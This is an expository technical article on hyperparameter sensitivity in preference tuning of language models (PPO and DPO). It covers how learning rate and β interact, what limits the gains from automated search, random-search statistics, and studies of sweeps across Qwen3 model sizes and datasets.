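# How much preference tuning depends on its settings, and what that implies for automated tuning

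## Preference tuning and the settings it depends on

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer that a person or an AI judge preferred, and uses them to train the model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through this stage. Before each run the developer has to set several numbers, such as the step size for each update, and these affect the quality of the finished model.

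*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for the whole procedure. Hired labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to reproduce them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference tuning starts from the resulting model, the SFT checkpoint. The later steps rely on comparisons between answers, because good example answers are expensive and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

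### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. Labellers can produce several pairs at once by ranking answers. Those at OpenAI ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Many developers now use a strong language model to choose the preferred answer, and some take their pairs from votes on web forums.

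To turn choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Giving each answer a single score is a strong assumption, because it can't represent circular preferences or two groups of judges who want different things.

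The reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from the SFT checkpoint by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The pairs that the network ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on training.

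### PPO: reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. If a language model chases the score without restraint, it drifts towards odd text that scores well and reads badly, or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual remedy is to hold it near a fixed model, the reference policy, which is nearly always the SFT checkpoint. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) If π is the model in training and π_ref the reference policy, the aim is to maximise

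average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and answers y that the model itself writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The constant λ is the KL coefficient, the price of drift.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does this in a loop. The model samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each one. The training program then subtracts the penalty token by token, comparing each token's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, an answer loses 0.2 from its score if the logs of the ratios between these probabilities add up to 10.

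To update the model, PPO uses another network, the value model, which predicts the reward the model can expect at each point in an answer. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely where the result is better than predicted and less likely where it is worse. PPO also clips the change, so a token stops contributing to further movement in the same direction once its probability leaves a band around its value at sampling time, commonly 20% either way. The program then discards the answers and samples new ones from the updated model. Researchers call this online training because the data always come from the current model.

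The loop takes a lot of compute. It uses up to four large networks (the model, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model), and generating the answers is slow.

### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the reward model and the sampling loop. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible model is

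π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

This is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can report. Put the model in training in the place of π\*, write β for λ, and the reward-model loss turns into the DPO loss:

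L = −log σ(β · Δ), where Δ = log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))

The margin Δ measures how much further the model has shifted from the reference policy towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one. Training on this loss resembles ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of pairs.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution, which real runs do not reach. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Lambert lists this among DPO's weaknesses in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. DPO also learns from answers collected beforehand, often from other models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this may limit exploration, because the model gets no feedback on the answers it starts to give during training.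 Both approaches remain in use. Training for the open model Olmo 3 included DPO, while Lambert thinks most laboratories have the engineers to run other methods with higher peak performance.

### What each setting does

One complete choice of settings for a run is a configuration. Five of the settings recur in almost every comparison.

The learning rate scales each update to the model's parameters. A rate that is too low leaves the model close to the SFT checkpoint, and one that is too high damages abilities the model already had. Most runs raise the rate over a short warm-up and then lower it, so papers quote the peak. DPO uses small learning rates. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran supervised fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and centred their DPO runs on rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶.

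The KL coefficient sets how much the reward must rise to offset a given amount of drift from the reference model. Its useful range depends on the reward model, since doubling every score halves the relative weight of the penalty. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying these methods with simulated feedback, settled on 0.02 for PPO with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones. A value copied from another project can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten even when the algorithm is the same.

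In theory, β takes over that role in DPO. A large β should keep the model close to the reference policy, and a small β should let it move away. Many later losses keep a similar constant, including some that have no reference policy. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats this constant simply as a temperature or scaling parameter.

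Batch size is the number of examples averaged into one update. A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of the right direction for the update but allows fewer updates from the same data, so changing the batch size often requires a new learning rate. PPO has two batch sizes. In *AlpacaFarm*, the model wrote 512 answers per round, and each gradient step used 256 of them.

An epoch is one pass through the data. Mahadik and colleagues trained for a single epoch on about 259,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 2,000 updates. More epochs let the model fit the pairs more closely, at the risk of memorising them. In PPO, "epoch" can also mean a pass over one round of sampled answers before the program discards them. *AlpacaFarm* made two passes over each round of answers and ten over its full set of prompts. Samples take a lot of compute to generate, and extra passes get more out of each one,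 but in later passes the model is learning from text it might no longer write.

### Why the KL coefficient and β behave differently

Many papers use the letter β for both constants, and in the derivation they are one and the same. In training they do different work. The KL coefficient multiplies an explicit penalty, which PPO measures afresh on every batch of new answers. If the model drifts too far, the penalty grows and pulls it back, and some implementations adjust the coefficient during the run to hold the drift near a target. DPO measures no drift on new answers. Its β sits inside the loss, and Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that it has two effects there. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

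−β · σ(−β · Δ)

The β inside the σ determines how large the margin must become before the pair stops affecting training, and a smaller β means the model has to move further. The β in front scales every update, so a smaller β also means smaller updates. At the start of training, the model equals the reference policy, so Δ is zero and the slope has size β/2. Under plain gradient descent, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the first updates ten times smaller, just as cutting the learning rate tenfold would. Most developers use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. This hides much of the effect, unless β is very small.

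Kruzhilov supposes that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. The margin at that point is (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1). If τ = 0.001, the model never leaves the reference policy at β = 0.002. The margin rises to about 280 at β = 0.0046, then falls to about 150 at β = 0.02 and 46 at β = 0.1. In this example, lowering β lets the model move further from the reference policy only until β reaches about 0.0046, and lowering it more makes the model move less. Judging a value of β therefore requires knowing the learning rate used with it, and a search that varies one while holding the other fixed can make a slow run look like a bad setting.

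### How results are scored

The most common measure of helpfulness is the judged win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer each time, and the win rate is the share that the tested model wins, with ties usually counting as half. Ouyang and colleagues used human labellers as judges. Most recent work uses a language model, which is cheap enough to repeat for every run but can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or text from its own model family. Evaluators counter position bias by showing each pair in both orders, and length bias by correcting for length, as the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 does. A win rate should also be read alongside the opponent, because winning 60% against the SFT checkpoint is very different from winning 60% against GPT-4.

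Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many models on one scale. A rating can be updated after each comparison, or fitted to all of them at once with the Bradley-Terry model. If one model leads another by d points, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 176 points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.44)), or about 73%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings and is the Bradley-Terry model in other units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of reward.

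Fixed benchmarks can be scored without subjective judgment. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with known answers, and IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. These benchmarks show whether preference tuning has damaged or improved particular abilities, but they give little evidence of whether people would like the answers.

Researchers usually report safety as the share of answers that are toxic, of harmful requests that the model fulfils, or of harmless requests that it refuses. The last two should be read together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. The results also depend on how harm is defined. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", found that this required too much guessing about how someone would use it, and switched to narrower questions,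 such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group.

A developer can use any of these scores to compare the runs in a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in chosen settings. A large gap between the best and worst runs shows that the choice of settings matters. It does not show that a machine would choose better than a careful person, because the worst runs may use settings that no experienced person would have kept. The case for automation depends on how much a search could improve on the work of someone who has already tuned the method well, both in the quality of the model and in the time taken to reach it.

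## How the spread between runs limits what a search can gain

Consider a sweep that covers the search space well. It contains a best run, a worst run and, somewhere between them, the run a competent person would have settled on. The spread is the distance from the worst run to the best. The headroom is the distance from the person's run, the human-tuned baseline, to the best. An automated search of the same space can gain no more than the headroom:

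gain from search ≤ best − human-tuned baseline ≤ best − worst

Most sweeps report the right-hand side, which can be far larger than the middle. In a sweep on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues found a spread of about 295 Elo points, which gives the best configuration an 84.5% chance of beating the worst. DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points, and the worst configurations scored below that checkpoint. If the 176 points are the gain of the best configuration, the worst one ended about 119 points below the SFT checkpoint. Keeping that checkpoint would then remove 40% of the spread without any skill at tuning.

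Normalised regret is the shortfall from the best run divided by the spread, so the headroom equals the person's regret times the spread. With a spread of 295 points, a regret of 0.5 leaves 148 points to gain and a regret of 0.1 leaves 30. The spread also depends on the range of settings in the sweep. Adding a learning rate a hundred times too high would ruin one more model and widen the spread without changing the headroom.

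### Tunability: headroom over a default

Research on smaller models includes a measure similar to headroom. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, define an algorithm's tunability on a dataset as the error of a reference configuration minus the error of the best configuration. They measured it for six standard classification algorithms on 38 datasets, using up to 500,000 random runs per algorithm. They fitted a model to these runs to predict the performance of any configuration, then searched its predictions for the best one.

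They measured tunability twice, once against the software's defaults and once against better defaults they derived from the runs. The scores below are in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Algorithm | Average gain over software default | Average gain over better default |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.042 |
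| Gradient boosting (xgboost) | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.006 |

The best configurations are the same in both columns. For gradient boosting, a better starting point removed two thirds of the apparent benefit of tuning.

A baseline can also be so good that it understates the gain from tuning. Probst and colleagues had chosen their better defaults on the same datasets they used for scoring. When they chose defaults on 90% of the datasets and scored them on the rest, the tunability of elastic net rose from 0.024 to 0.037. Measured by accuracy, it rose from 0.019 to 0.042, the same as against the software default. A human-tuned baseline picked with hindsight would hide some of the possible gain in the same way. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021) repeated the exercise on 200 datasets with 500 configurations each and again found support vector machines and gradient boosting among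 the most tunable algorithms and random forests among the least. It summarised the gains by their standard deviation across datasets, so its figures show how much the gains vary, not how large they are. The definition of tunability carries over to preference tuning, though these numbers do not.

### The expected best of n random trials

How much of the headroom a search captures depends on how many runs it can afford. The simplest search to analyse is random search, which draws each configuration independently from the search space. Let F(x) be the probability that one run scores at most x. The best of n runs scores at most x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, and averaging over that density gives its expected value:

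E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here f is the density of a single score. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, show that if scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n scores is μ + σ · c, where c depends only on n. They give c = 1.539 for ten trials, and Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.508 for a hundred. For a thousand, c is about 3.24, using the approximation c ≈ (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

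Suppose the scores in a search space have a standard deviation of 50 Elo points.

| Random trials | c | Expected best, above the mean | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.539 | 77 | 154 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 125 | 251 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 162 | 324 |

The normal curve is symmetric, so the expected gap between the best and worst runs is twice the expected gap between the best run and the mean. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives an expected range of 3.078 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100.

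Ten trials gain 77 points over a single random run. The next 90 add 48 points, and the 900 after that add 37. Gwern also gives an upper bound on the expected gain, σ · √(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of trials. Doubling that bound requires raising the number of trials to its fourth power.

If a person tries ten configurations at random and keeps the best, a random search with 100 trials would beat that result by 48 points on average, a win rate of 57%. But the spread among the 100 runs would be about 251 points. An experienced person would choose better than chance, so the search would gain less. The best of ten trials also varies by luck from one search to the next, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Google's *Quasi-random search*, a page in its tuning guide, describes a case in which luck still mattered at 20 trials. Lucky and unlucky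 searches there probably differed by more than repeated training runs with identical settings.

The normal curve is a convenient approximation, but it fails for the highest scores. It has no maximum, so the formula implies that gains never end, while a real search space has a best configuration. Failed runs also inflate σ without raising the best score. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 configurations for each of three tasks: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. Near the best configuration, the average score fell roughly as a quadratic function of the hyperparameters, with normally distributed noise around that average. This held over a third to a half of each search space.

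Without noise, the probability that a random trial lands within a small distance g of the best possible score is proportional to g^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of settings, meaning those that influence the result. The gap between the best score found and the best possible score therefore shrinks roughly as k^(−2/γ) after k trials. Ten times as many trials cut the gap about tenfold with two effective settings and about threefold with four. If preference tuning behaves similarly, and only the learning rate and β matter much, a modest search will come close to the best possible score.

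### Why about 60 trials are often enough

A second calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. Call a configuration good if it belongs to the top 5% of the search space. One random trial misses this group with probability 0.95, and n trials all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit,

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That makes 59 trials, usually rounded to 60. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) uses the same formula for a target that fills 1% of the space, which would take 299 trials for the same confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of settings.

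The rule is weaker than it sounds because the top 5% of configurations may include mediocre scores. In the example with a standard deviation of 50, the top 5% begins 82 points above the mean, which is 80 points below the expected best of 1,000 trials. The guarantee also depends on how the developer defines the search space. Doubling its size with useless configurations halves the share of good ones and raises the number of trials needed from 59 to 119.

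Bergstra and Bengio tested random search on neural networks with seven settings. On a set of image-classification tasks, 8 random trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials. Only one to four of the seven settings mattered on each task, so many runs in a grid only vary settings that don't matter. A nine-run grid over two settings also tests only three values of each, while nine random runs test nine. Mahadik and colleagues ran a 3 × 3 grid of learning rates and β values at every model size. Their grid has this limitation, which is one reason they extended it where the scores looked promising.

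Random search did less well against tuning that involved a person than against grid search alone. Bergstra and Bengio compared it with a careful combination of manual and grid search on deep belief networks, an older type of neural network with 32 settings in this experiment. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one.

### Estimating the curve from runs already made

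In practice nobody knows F, but a developer who has run a random search can estimate it from the scores. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, call the result expected validation performance: the score to expect from the best of n trials on data held back from training. If B runs have scores v₁ to v_B, sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is

Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

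For example, if three runs score 0, 50 and 100, their weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 when n = 2, and the expected best of two is about 72. Plotting the estimate for every n up to B shows the best score to expect from smaller budgets. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets larger than B.

The curve can show that the better method depends on the search budget. On a task of classifying the sentiment of sentences, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple method, did better than a neural network for budgets below ten trials but worse for larger ones. The curve can also be used to measure a person's tuning after the fact. For BiDAF, a question-answering model whose developers had not reported how they tuned it, random search needed 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the published one. Dodge and colleagues suspected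 that the developers had tuned by hand. The same comparison could estimate how many random-search trials it would take to match a human-tuned baseline for preference tuning.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average. It draws trials with replacement, so one run can appear more than once in the same imagined search. In the example above, the three possible pairs of different runs have an average best of 83, not 72. They also tested the bootstrap, the usual resampling method for error bars. With 50 runs, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

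Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample. In their simulations the original estimate had the smallest average squared error, and with 15 to 30 trials it led to the wrong choice between two models less often. That is a good reason to prefer the original estimate for comparing methods, but it tends to fall short of the true best, so it cannot safely serve as an upper bound. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) supplies confidence bands that hold for small samples and any distribution of scores, and it favours the median best score over the mean.

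### Two kinds of speedup

An automated search can reach the quality of the human-tuned baseline sooner, or reach a higher quality in the time the person would have taken. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) measures the first kind of gain. Its benchmark, AlgoPerf, sets a target error on held-out data for each task and measures the time a training algorithm takes to reach it. Entrants must account for the tuning their algorithm needs, since a fast final run may have followed many slow, failed ones.

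A search can reach a fixed quality sooner by using fewer runs or shorter ones. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of configurations became useful after 20–30% of training. If a developer trains 16 candidates to 25% and finishes only the leader, the search takes the equivalent of 4.75 full runs instead of 16. That is a speedup of 3.4 if the early leader is a good choice.

A search method's advantage can be stated as a saving in time or a gain in quality, and the best-of-n curve converts one into the other. In the normal example, a method that does as well in 100 trials as random search does in 1,000 has a tenfold speedup, or equivalently a gain of 37 Elo points. Google's guide notes that random search with twice the budget competes well with more elaborate methods, though they beat it easily on some problems. At 100 trials, doubling the budget adds only 12 points. A large saving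 in time can therefore correspond to a small gain in quality, so a speedup figure is hard to interpret without the quality it refers to.

Tuning is also only part of a project. Developers have to collect preference data, run supervised fine-tuning and check the final model. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward for parallel computing, gives the effect on the whole. If tuning takes a share f of the project's time and automation makes it s times faster, the new duration is (1 − f) + f/s of the old one, so

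overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) ≤ 1 / (1 − f)

The limit on the right is the speedup if tuning took no time. If tuning takes a fifth of the project, removing it makes the project 1.25 times as fast. If it takes half, the limit is 2, and making tuning four times as fast makes the project 1.6 times as fast. The share f should count only time that holds up the rest of the work. A sweep that runs overnight while people label data may use a lot of compute but delay nothing. The law also assumes that the aim stays the same, so it doesn't limit improvements in quality.

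### When the bound holds

Measured headroom is a true upper bound only under certain conditions, some of which matter more than others. One is that the strength of the human-tuned baseline is known. If the baseline is weaker than what a competent person would achieve, the headroom estimate is too high, so the bound is still valid but loose. Often there is no way to tell how strong the baseline was. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 10% reported the number of tuning trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

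Sparse sampling does more harm, because it can make the estimate too low. The best run in a sweep gives only a lower limit on the best score in the space, because a better configuration may lie between the grid points. A developer therefore needs either enough trials for the curve to flatten or a fitted model of its upper end. Lourie and colleagues' method gives a confidence interval for the best possible average score, and they tested its extrapolations from 48 trials.

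The score also has to measure the quality the developer wants. A ceiling on judged win rate does not limit gains in safety, and choosing runs by a noisy or indirect score achieves less of the possible gain than the formulas suggest.

Finally, the search space has to stay fixed. When Bergstra and Bengio also let random search choose how to preprocess the images, many of the new options were harmful, and the search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the old grid consistently. With 64 or more trials, however, it found better models than the search of the smaller space had. Sampling the smaller space could not have revealed that gain, because that space did not contain the configurations that produced it.

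## Learning rate, β and the choice of loss in DPO and its variants

Developers who use DPO mostly tune the learning rate and β. The two interact, so tuning one and then the other can miss the best pair. Developers can also replace DPO's loss with one of many published alternatives. Researchers often claim that these beat DPO, but such claims depend on how well they tuned their DPO baselines.

### Why the two settings depend on each other

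Two runs by Kruzhilov show the interaction. Both used plain gradient descent to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 AI-labelled preference pairs. One run had a learning rate of 10⁻³ and β = 0.01, and the other had half that learning rate and twice that β. The learning rate times β was therefore the same in both, so they started at the same speed. Their validation losses stayed nearly identical, but the finished models differed about threefold in KL divergence from the reference policy and by about 14 percentage points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

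The DPO loss depends on β only through the product β · Δ, where Δ is the margin between the preferred and the rejected answer. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore doubles the margin required to reach the same loss. As a result, a learning rate tuned at one value of β is suited to only one target margin.

In real runs, too, lowering β at a fixed learning rate moves the model further only up to a point. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent on the human-labelled dataset HelpSteer3, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the model hardly moved at β = 0.0005.

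The formula for an AdamW step shows when that optimiser hides β's effect on the size of the updates. If m and v are the running averages of the gradient and of its square, both with β factored out, the step is

−η · m / (√v + ε/β)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Unless β is very small, the term ε/β is negligible and β drops out of the step size. For Qwen3-4B, Kruzhilov estimated that at the start of training AdamW's step falls to half its full size at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. The usual values, from 0.01 to 0.2, are more than ten thousand times larger. In an ordinary DPO run, then, β has almost no direct effect on the speed of learning.

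The interaction remains because β still determines how much each pair counts. A pair's weight is σ(−β · Δ), where Δ is its margin. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when β · Δ reaches 2, which takes a margin of 200 at β = 0.01 and 50 at β = 0.04. If the learning rate is so low that margins only reach 5, every pair keeps at least 90% of its starting weight under either value, so β hardly matters. At a high learning rate, the margins grow large enough for β to limit their further growth.

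Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β, so that the size of the gradient at the start of training no longer depends on β, while the best solution stays the same. With suitably rescaled learning rates, eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference between this form and ordinary DPO. The change could make a search for good settings easier, especially with very small β or plain gradient descent, but it does not raise the best score the search can find.

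### Seventy configurations across five model sizes

Mahadik and colleagues have studied learning rate and β in the most detail. They gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the same supervised fine-tuning, then ran DPO on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Olmo 3 project. They trained every model with all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Extra configurations brought the totals to 10, 10, 18, 15 and 17, from the smallest model to the largest. They kept all other DPO settings fixed and ran each configuration once.

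Mahadik and colleagues scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four of these (an Elo rating, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2) use a language model to judge open-ended answers. The other seven are fixed tests of mathematics, science, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. To combine the scores, they expressed each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average configuration and took the mean. Including further runs on three Llama models and a second dataset, the project used 11,849 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours.

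The 295-point Elo spread at 4B comes from 16 configurations, with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. Varying each setting eightfold therefore produced a spread larger than DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint. Both ranges are plausible. A developer who copied a learning rate from a recipe for a smaller model could easily end up anywhere in the learning-rate range.

The best configuration depended on the model's size and on the kind of score. Each entry below gives the learning rate and then β.

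| Model | Best on all eleven | Best on chat | Best on fixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 |

Larger models generally did better with lower learning rates, especially on chat. At 8B, however, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was ten times higher than the best for the chat benchmarks, so no single configuration was best for both. The 0.6B row is the least reliable, because two AI judges ranked the nine shared configurations at that size in nearly unrelated orders.

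Many of the best configurations are at the edge of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. The lowest β tested scored best on all eleven benchmarks together at every model size, and the lowest learning rate tested scored best on chat at 4B and 8B.

### How typical runs compare with the best

Estimating the headroom requires knowing roughly how far an ordinary run falls short of the best. Preliminary searches by Mahadik and colleagues provide some evidence. In these searches, an algorithm chose 20 configurations per model size, with β as high as 1, to minimise validation loss. Because validation loss was a poor guide to chat quality, the runs the algorithm picked as best were spread widely across the chat-quality rankings, and their normalised regret shows how quickly quality falls with rank.

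| Model | Score | Rank of the run | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | All eleven | 5th of 19 | 0.13 |
| 14B | Chat | 5th of 20 | 0.17 |
| 0.6B | All eleven | 4th of 20 | 0.20 |
| 8B | All eleven | 8th of 16 | 0.11 |
| 8B | Fixed tests | 9th of 16 | 0.29 |
| 0.6B | Chat | 11th of 20 | 0.26 |
| 1.7B | Fixed tests | 10th of 18 | 0.36 |
| 4B | Chat | 16th of 19 | 0.48 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 16th of 18 | 0.89 |

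The four middle runs in the table have regrets between 0.11 and 0.36, whereas a mid-ranked run would have a regret of about 0.5 if scores were evenly spaced. Most configurations therefore seem to score in the upper part of the range, while a few bad ones widen it.

If the Elo scores in the 4B grid have the same shape, the median run would trail the best by about 32 to 106 points, and the best would beat it 55% to 65% of the time. This estimate is rough because the preliminary searches started from different SFT checkpoints, and because an algorithm that concentrates on promising regions produces fewer bad runs than a random search over the same ranges. Still, a competent person should do better than the median run, so the headroom in such a grid is probably well under half the spread.

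### Carrying settings to another model or dataset

Many developers skip the sweep and reuse a configuration that worked elsewhere. Mahadik and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance, using the nine configurations that all the models shared. At 0.6B and 1.7B, the best of the nine was a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01. At 4B, that configuration had a regret of 0.997, almost as bad as the worst of the nine, and the best had the same β but half the learning rate.

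The difference in size between two models did not predict how poorly one model's settings would work on the other. The configuration that was nearly the worst at 4B had a regret of only 0.287 at 8B. The best configuration at 8B had a regret of 0.028 at 4B, while the best at 4B had a regret of 0.222 at 8B and 0.784 at 14B. Settings also did not carry over reliably between model families. The rank correlation was 0.67 between Qwen3-0.6B and a 1B Llama, −0.67 between Qwen3-4B and a 3B Llama, and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

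These regrets are relative to nine configurations, each trained once. A regret of 1 identifies the worst of the nine but doesn't measure how bad it is in absolute terms, and small differences such as 0.028 may come from the random seed.

Changing the preference data had a larger effect. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by repeating the nine configurations on UltraFeedback from the same SFT checkpoints and scoring them on all eleven benchmarks.

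| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci winner on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback winner on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

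At 8B and 14B, the best configuration for each dataset was the worst for the other. Training length may be part of the reason. One pass over Dolci took 2,031 updates, while one pass over the smaller UltraFeedback took about 469. Multiplying the number of updates by the best peak learning rate at 8B and 14B gives 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback, so the models may have needed a similar total amount of change on both datasets. This does not explain the change in β, and it fits the 4B result less well. The best learning rates for UltraFeedback were the highest tested, so the true optimum may be higher.

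The regret of 1.00 comes from copying a configuration unchanged. A human-tuned baseline should avoid at least some of it, since an experienced person would probably raise the learning rate for a run with a quarter as many updates. The result supports having automated tuning run a new search for each new model and dataset, because a stored table of good settings would often fail.

### Why a smaller sweep found almost no effect

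Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. They tried three learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.2, then three values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 at the best learning rate. Accuracy was 89.75% at the lowest learning rate and 89.61% at the highest. Across the values of β, it stayed between 89.69% and 89.75%.

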